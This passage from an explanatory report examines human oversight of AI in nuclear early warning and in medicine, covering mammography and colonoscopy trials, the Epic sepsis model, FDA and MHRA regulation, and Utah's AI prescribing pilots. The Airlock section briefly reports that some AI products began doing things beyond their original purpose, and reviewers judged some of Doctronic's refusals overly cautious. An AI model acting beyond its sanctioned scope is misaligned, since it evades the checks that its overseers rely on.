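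Petrov's main reason for doubting the warning, that a real attack would be large, would have misled an officer in November 1979. Screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Staff discovered the mistake within minutes by checking the satellites and radars directly, which showed no missiles. Petrov had to rely mostly on a judgment about what an attack should look like, rather than on independent evidence like this.

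### What states have promised

In 2022, the United States, the United Kingdom and France each committed to human control over actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Russia did not join either statement.

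The 2022 wording is broader than the wording with China because it also covers the information that reaches the leader. A president could make the decision personally and still depend entirely on an AI that had selected the radar tracks, estimated the number of missiles and recommended a response. The president might then have no way to detect an error. None of the statements includes a way to verify that the control is real, and states are unlikely to open their warning systems to foreign inspectors.

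### Minutes to decide

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. After officers have detected and assessed an attack, a president may have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond.

Even a very good reviewer is a weak safeguard if real attacks are much rarer than false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a real attack happens once in 1,000 years and a convincing false alarm once in ten. An officer who recognises 95% of the false alarms would still report five of them as real for every actual attack. An AI that reduced false alarms could therefore help a great deal, unless it also made the remaining ones more convincing.

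Nobody could safely measure that 95% under normal working conditions. Airports can insert pictures of bombs into a screener's work without warning, but a secret test of nuclear warning officers could start a nuclear war. In effect, the 1979 incident was such a test, run by accident. Exercises therefore have to run on isolated equipment, with people who know it is an exercise. Those people may be calmer and more sceptical than they would be at night in a crisis.

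Since nobody can show that the reviewer is reliable enough, states need other safeguards. One is to require warnings from two sensors that work on different principles, so that sunlight reflecting off a cloud can't trigger both. Another is to ensure that a person's failure to act never leads to a launch. The most valuable may be to give leaders more time. A country whose submarines can survive an attack and respond later doesn't have to decide before the first warhead lands.

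In 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, again called for *fail-safe reviews*. Each nuclear-armed state would examine its own weapons, warning systems and chain of command for ways an accident, false warning, cyberattack or unauthorised person could lead to a launch, then fix the problems it found. The United States carried out such a review in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in December 2021.

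A state can conduct these reviews without an agreement with its rivals and without revealing its secrets. But because each government reviews itself, its reviewers may share its officers' assumptions, and other countries can't tell whether it fixed the problems they found. States could still exchange methods, such as how they isolate exercises from live systems, and each could appoint reviewers from outside the command they examine.

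Some military planners object to longer decision times because an enemy might be more tempted to attack if it hoped to destroy a country's leaders or missiles before they could respond. This concern is more serious for a country with few weapons that could survive a first strike. For a country with submarines at sea, waiting an extra hour would add much less risk and would give officers time to check whether a missile warning is real.

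## Medicine: trials of clinicians and stepwise removal of review

Hospitals can test their reviewers fairly directly, whereas nobody can plant a false missile attack in a warning officer's normal shift. Researchers can give an AI to some clinicians and not others, then follow the patients to find out which diagnoses were wrong. Medicine therefore has more direct evidence than aviation or nuclear power on how AI changes the work of the people who check it.

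### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. No AI was involved, and the researchers chose the suggestions. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

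| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that real products are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient depended on these readings. The gaps in the table also include any help the readers got from correct suggestions, so they probably overstate the harm of a wrong suggestion compared with no suggestion.

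A later experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers look for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans. In some scans, the AI had marked a healthy artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases. Each percentage comes from 30 readings, but both experiments suggest that skill offers some protection against wrong suggestions.

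Training may not help as much. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose advice from a language model contained serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the advice without the errors. Since every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped.

Readers can also miss cancers when the AI fails to mark them. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, their median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% for the same cases without AI. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the study is a poor guide to how often this happens in a clinic.

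### MASAI: one radiologist instead of two

The largest randomised trial supports using AI to help read mammograms, although these experiments would suggest keeping it away from them. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported or standard reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In standard reading, two radiologists examine every mammogram. In the AI-supported group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The AI also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

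Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and had 44% less reading to do. These benefits might not have justified using AI if the radiologists had also missed more of the dangerous cancers, so the trial's main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years.

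Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026).

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported reading if it raised the interval cancer rate by no more than 20%. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so AI-supported reading met this criterion, though the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

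Given the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, these rates amount to about 75 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses, so it can't establish how much the women benefited.

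MASAI is still strong evidence that a hospital can safely remove some human review. Most women had one human reader instead of two, and the results were about as good or better. But the finding applies to one AI in one country's screening programme. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found in screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, a software update would therefore change which cancers get a second reader.

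### PRAIM: an alert after the radiologist has decided

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites in Germany. In this study, called PRAIM, two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use the AI.

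For radiologists who used it, the AI tagged clearly unsuspicious mammograms as "normal" in the worklist and provided a *safety net* for those it classified as highly suspicious. The radiologist first read a highly suspicious mammogram without any marks on it. If they called it normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious area outlined, and they had to either change their decision or reject the alert. When at least one reader considered a case suspicious, both readers discussed it with a head radiologist before recalling the woman for more tests.

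Radiologists in the AI group saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all the cancers found in that group. The other radiologist might have found some of the 204 without the alert. False alerts mainly took up radiologists' time. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on cases with an alert, compared with 16 seconds on those tagged normal.

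With AI, the detection rate after statistical adjustment was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and slightly fewer women were recalled. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that doesn't always become dangerous.

PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI because it was not randomized. Radiologists used the AI more often on easy cases, and the unadjusted detection rates were much closer than the adjusted ones, at 6.4 and 6.0, so the conclusion depends heavily on the adjustment. Eisemann and colleagues tested the adjustment by repeating the analysis with a made-up intervention, which correctly showed almost no effect. Some of them worked for Vara, which makes the AI.

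Their counts also contain a possible sign of complacency. Among mammograms that the AI had classed as normal, radiologists found cancer in about one in 4,300 when neither of them used the AI or saw its classification, and in one in 7,700 when at least one used it. These rates rest on only 25 and 20 cancers, and the two groups of women may have differed, so chance or selection could explain the gap. But we would also expect this gap if radiologists looked less carefully at images tagged "normal".

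A single reading of all 154,891 "normal" mammograms in the AI group takes about 1,680 hours at the average of 39 seconds each, or 84 hours for each of the 20 cancers found. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group if nobody had read them. A screening programme might reasonably prefer to spend those hours on harder images, but it would miss a few cancers that a person would have caught.

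### Why AI helps in one arrangement and misleads in another

The PRAIM alert came after the radiologist had made a judgment, so it could not anchor the first reading. It pointed to a place the radiologist could check quickly, and it could only make them more suspicious. The suggestions in the 2023 experiment graded the whole mammogram, and a wrong one could make a cancer look harmless.

Timing can't be the whole explanation, because MASAI's radiologists had the AI's help while they were reading. The AI's accuracy matters as well. Suppose radiologists find 71% of cancers unaided. With AI, they find 85% of those it marks and, as in the NHS experiment, 39% of those it doesn't. If the AI marks a share c of all cancers, the share they find is:

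0.85c + 0.39(1 − c)

Radiologists find more than 71% of cancers if the AI marks more than about 70% of them. They find 80% if the AI marks 90%, but only 62% if it marks half, even though the readers and their tendency to rely on the AI are the same in both cases.

The results of an experiment with many planted AI errors and a trial with few can therefore both be right. But AI can improve the average result and still harm particular patients. In the example where the AI marks 90% of cancers, women whose cancers it doesn't mark would have been better off without it, so a clinic should measure detection separately for the cancers its AI misses.

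The task matters too. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, half of them with GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that a marked spot is easy to check, while checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The trial did not test this explanation.

### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

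Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for *adenomas*, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the video as the doctor withdraws the camera. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they did not.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors perform without AI after getting used to it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

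The fall in detection is consistent with deskilling, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show why detection changed. Patients may have been healthier in the later months, or doctors may have used the AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas. The fall remained after adjustment for recorded differences between patients, but adjustment cannot account for unrecorded ones. Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have lost concentration without the prompts rather than lost skill.

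Researchers in Norway have since had 13 doctors perform colonoscopies in a planned sequence, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies and reports the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
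|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI. Neither group did clearly better or worse after having the AI than before, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients.

This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a fall from 28% to about 23%. The AI had not helped them, so they may never have come to rely on it. The study also left out the smallest growths, where AI can help a lot. The less experienced doctors had two more years of practice by the end, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

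A better test would randomly assign clinics to work with or without AI for a year, then have all of them work without it for a few months. Both groups would go through the same seasons and gain the same experience. Until someone does this, it makes sense for clinics to keep measuring unaided detection, but they have little reason to assume that it must fall.

### The Epic sepsis model

Clinicians may also be unable to notice that a system works badly. Epic, an American maker of hospital records software, sold a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model before anyone independent had evaluated it.

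In 2021, researchers tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. They calculated its *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. A coin toss would give 0.5. Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, but the researchers found 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false.

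Doctors had not recognised how poor these results were. They dealt with alerts one patient at a time, and could learn little from a single false alert about the rate across thousands of patients. The hospital has to collect those figures, because careful review by individuals cannot replace them.

One hospital's figures may not hold for another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the same model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in later tests elsewhere. Even if a model separates patients equally well at two hospitals, its alerts can be right less often at the one where sepsis is rarer. With the detection and false alarm rates found in 2021, about 13% of alerts would be right in a hospital where 7% of patients develop sepsis, but only 4% in one where 2% do.

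The model has improved. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the model's second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. But results still varied widely between institutions, and most alerts were false. The researchers advise each hospital to test the model locally and find ways to silence unnecessary alerts.

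Google's mammography AI did well on 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS screening services. When 12 sites ran it on new cases without letting it affect care, the data differed enough from the earlier images that the AI's threshold needed adjusting, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

A hospital can test the model locally without a huge sample. To estimate a detection rate near 33% to within ten percentage points, it needs about 85 patients with sepsis, or about 1,200 hospital stays if 7% of patients develop it. The hospital can run the model silently during the test, so that its alerts don't change treatment and distort the comparison. It would have to repeat the test after each major update to the model.

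### The FDA's independent-review test

American law exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if, among other criteria, a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software that fails any of the criteria counts as a device. Its maker can still sell it but must meet the FDA's requirements. Programs that analyse medical images, such as the mammography AIs, are not exempt in any case.

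The FDA revised its interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued in early January and replaced on 29 January. The agency now considers time pressure as part of the independent-review test. A doctor who must act within minutes may have no time to study the reasons for a recommendation, however well the software presents them. According to the National Law Review, the FDA will also consider how automated the software is. Covington notes that the agency has not defined when a decision is "time-critical", so the maker of a sepsis alert can't be sure whether the term covers its product.

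The new guidance is also more lenient about the number of options exempt software must offer. Such software previously had to offer a list, but the law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the FDA will now tolerate a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate. This avoids padding the list with bad options, though it gives the doctor less to compare and lets the maker decide that the alternatives aren't worth showing.

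The test only covers whether the software lets a doctor check its recommendations. Doctors may not do so, and a maker can pass without measuring how many wrong recommendations they catch. For recommendations that could seriously injure a patient, the FDA could reasonably ask for a trial with seeded errors before it treats the doctor as a safeguard. Requiring a trial for every program that looks up a drug dose would be excessive.

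### The AI Airlock

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) works with makers of medical AI in its AI Airlock to find out where existing rules don't fit their products. Its partners in the Airlock include the health department, the NHS AI Lab and Team AB, which represents organisations that certify devices.

Four projects took part in the pilot, after a fifth company, Lenus Health, withdrew its software for predicting risks in patients with lung disease. According to a UK government press release, Philips tested generative AI that writes the final impression in a radiology report, the summary of the main findings. A radiologist who has just studied the scan can compare the summary with what they saw, so review has a good chance of working for this task.

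Another product, described in MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort*, suggests treatments and warns about drug interactions. It draws on a library of verified medical knowledge, which makes its answers easier to trace to a source, and it gives no answer if it finds too little information in it. But the doctor still depends on the software to detect when the library is inadequate, and an answer based on an incomplete set of guidelines could look as well supported as a good one.

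According to MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026), the second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven technologies, including software that writes clinical notes. Without technical limits, some of the products began to do things beyond their original purpose. This makes review harder because doctors check for the errors they expect. A doctor who reads a note for transcription mistakes might overlook a diagnosis that nobody mentioned in the consultation.

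The second phase also highlighted the need for adequate human oversight and for better guidance on *predetermined change control plans*. In such a plan, a maker lists future updates and the tests each must pass, so that it needn't seek new approval every time. The Airlock's participants concluded that the pass marks should reflect what matters clinically. For a mammography AI, that could mean requiring the maker to show how an update changes which cancers only one radiologist reads.

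The Airlock is joint testing only in a limited sense. The MHRA helped to frame the questions and advised on methods, but its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* states that the companies did all the testing and analysis themselves. The agency also described the pilot's tests as a "snapshot" of longer validation work. The programme is therefore useful for finding problems with the rules, but it provides much weaker evidence that a given product is safe. That evidence would be stronger if two hospitals repeated each company's main test using a shared protocol.

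### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is testing what happens when a doctor's approval is removed in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported on 5 October that the state had authorised an AI from Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments.

Adults in Utah fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles with a phone. The AI then chooses a treatment plan from an approved set. It can prescribe only creams and other treatments for the skin, and the pilot excludes severe acne. The company charges from $4.99 a month, and patients can message a doctor at any time.

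| Stage | Review before the patient gets the prescription | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | A physician approves every prescription | Not needed for approval |
| Up to 500 patients | None | A physician reviews every case |
| Later patients | None | A physician reviews a sample |

Published accounts of the pilot's review stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly reviews of a sample in the third. Lund's *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage, that reviews of every case happen at least weekly in the second, and that the sample in the third is 10% of prescriptions each month. Physicians also review every case with a side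 effect.

The human is in the loop only in the first stage. In later stages, a patient may already be using the wrong cream when a physician sees the case, so the physician can stop further harm and help correct the system but can't prevent the error.

#### What a clean record would show

Suppose the physicians find no wrong prescriptions among the first 100. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3%. After 500 without an error, the bound is about 0.6%. If the AI later treated 100,000 people, an error rate of 0.6% would mean 600 wrong prescriptions.

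Both bounds assume that the physicians notice every error. If they catch only a share d, then n reviews without a detected error give a bound of about:

3/(n × d)

With a detection rate of 60%, the bounds rise to 5% and 1%. If the physicians approve everything without looking, the detection rate is zero and the record provides no evidence about the AI, however long it is.

A clean record also can't rule out rare harm. If one prescription in 10,000 causes a serious injury, there is a 95% chance that none of the first 500 patients will suffer one. Among 100,000 patients, about ten would. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000 would require following about 30,000 patients carefully and finding no serious injuries. Some harms depend on facts that the AI may never learn. For instance, doctors avoid certain acne creams during pregnancy, but a patient may not know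 she is pregnant.

#### The rules for moving on

Lund reports that Nolla must meet safety targets before each new stage, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and needs the state's written approval. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

An AI could easily meet the second target by luck, as the calculation for rare injuries shows. The first target is also an unreliable test with so few cases. If it means agreement on at least 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, an AI with a true agreement rate of 93% would pass about 29% of the time. One with a true rate of 96%, roughly what Nolla says its system has already achieved, would fail about 21% of the time.

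Agreement is also a doubtful measure of correctness. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may be anchored by it, and two physicians who both see it can make the same mistake. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, is one of the physicians overseeing the pilot. The company benefits when its reviewers agree with its AI, even if Fadul is an excellent reviewer.

An earlier Utah pilot shows how much the definition matters. Since January 2026, an AI from the company Doctronic has handled renewals of 191 common medicines, so far with a physician still checking its decisions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. Counting both reviews, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate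 in 97% of cases. Doctronic would meet Nolla's 95% standard only by the second measure.

The reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has since begun an independent review. Doctronic's reviewers also considered 31% of the AI's refusals overly cautious, and the company says it can adjust the system to approve more. That may help patients, but the earlier results would not count fully towards a bound on the changed system's error rate, especially for patients the AI used to refuse.

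Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started. In April 2026, the board urged the state to suspend the pilot, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports. State officials replied that they had vetted the safety plan thoroughly, and later set up a joint working group with the board. Nolla consulted the board before its launch.

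#### After full review ends

The third stage can reveal a sudden failure if enough people use the service. Suppose an update raises the error rate to 5%, physicians review 10% of prescriptions, and they catch 60% of the errors they see. With 1,000 prescriptions a month, they would see about five errors and catch three. With 100 a month, they would catch one about every three months. The state should therefore set a minimum number of reviews as well as a percentage.

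The state could also learn much more from the first two stages with little extra work. Physicians could choose a treatment from the questionnaire and photographs before they see the AI's choice. Nolla could also add invented patients with wrong prescriptions, which would never reach a pharmacy. If physicians caught all the errors in 59 such cases, the state would have good evidence that they miss no more than 5% of similar errors. Mixed in with 500 real patients, the invented ones would make up about one case in ten. Somebody independent of Nolla should write these cases. The pilot should return to full review after a serious error or a major update.

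The state has kept some protection that doesn't depend on the physicians. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs. It lasts 12 months, allows for outside auditors, and includes a statement that it is not an endorsement.

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the app is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. The exemption for software whose recommendations a professional can independently review looks hard to apply from the second stage on, when no professional sees the recommendation before it takes effect.

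Acne is a reasonable place to try this. Most wrong prescriptions for a cream will cause irritated skin or no improvement, and some of the patients would otherwise get no treatment, so an error rate of 0.6% may be acceptable. That rate would be much harder to accept for the diabetes, blood pressure and psychiatric medicines that Doctronic's system handles, because 500 cases without an error would not rule out serious harm to several patients in every 1,000.
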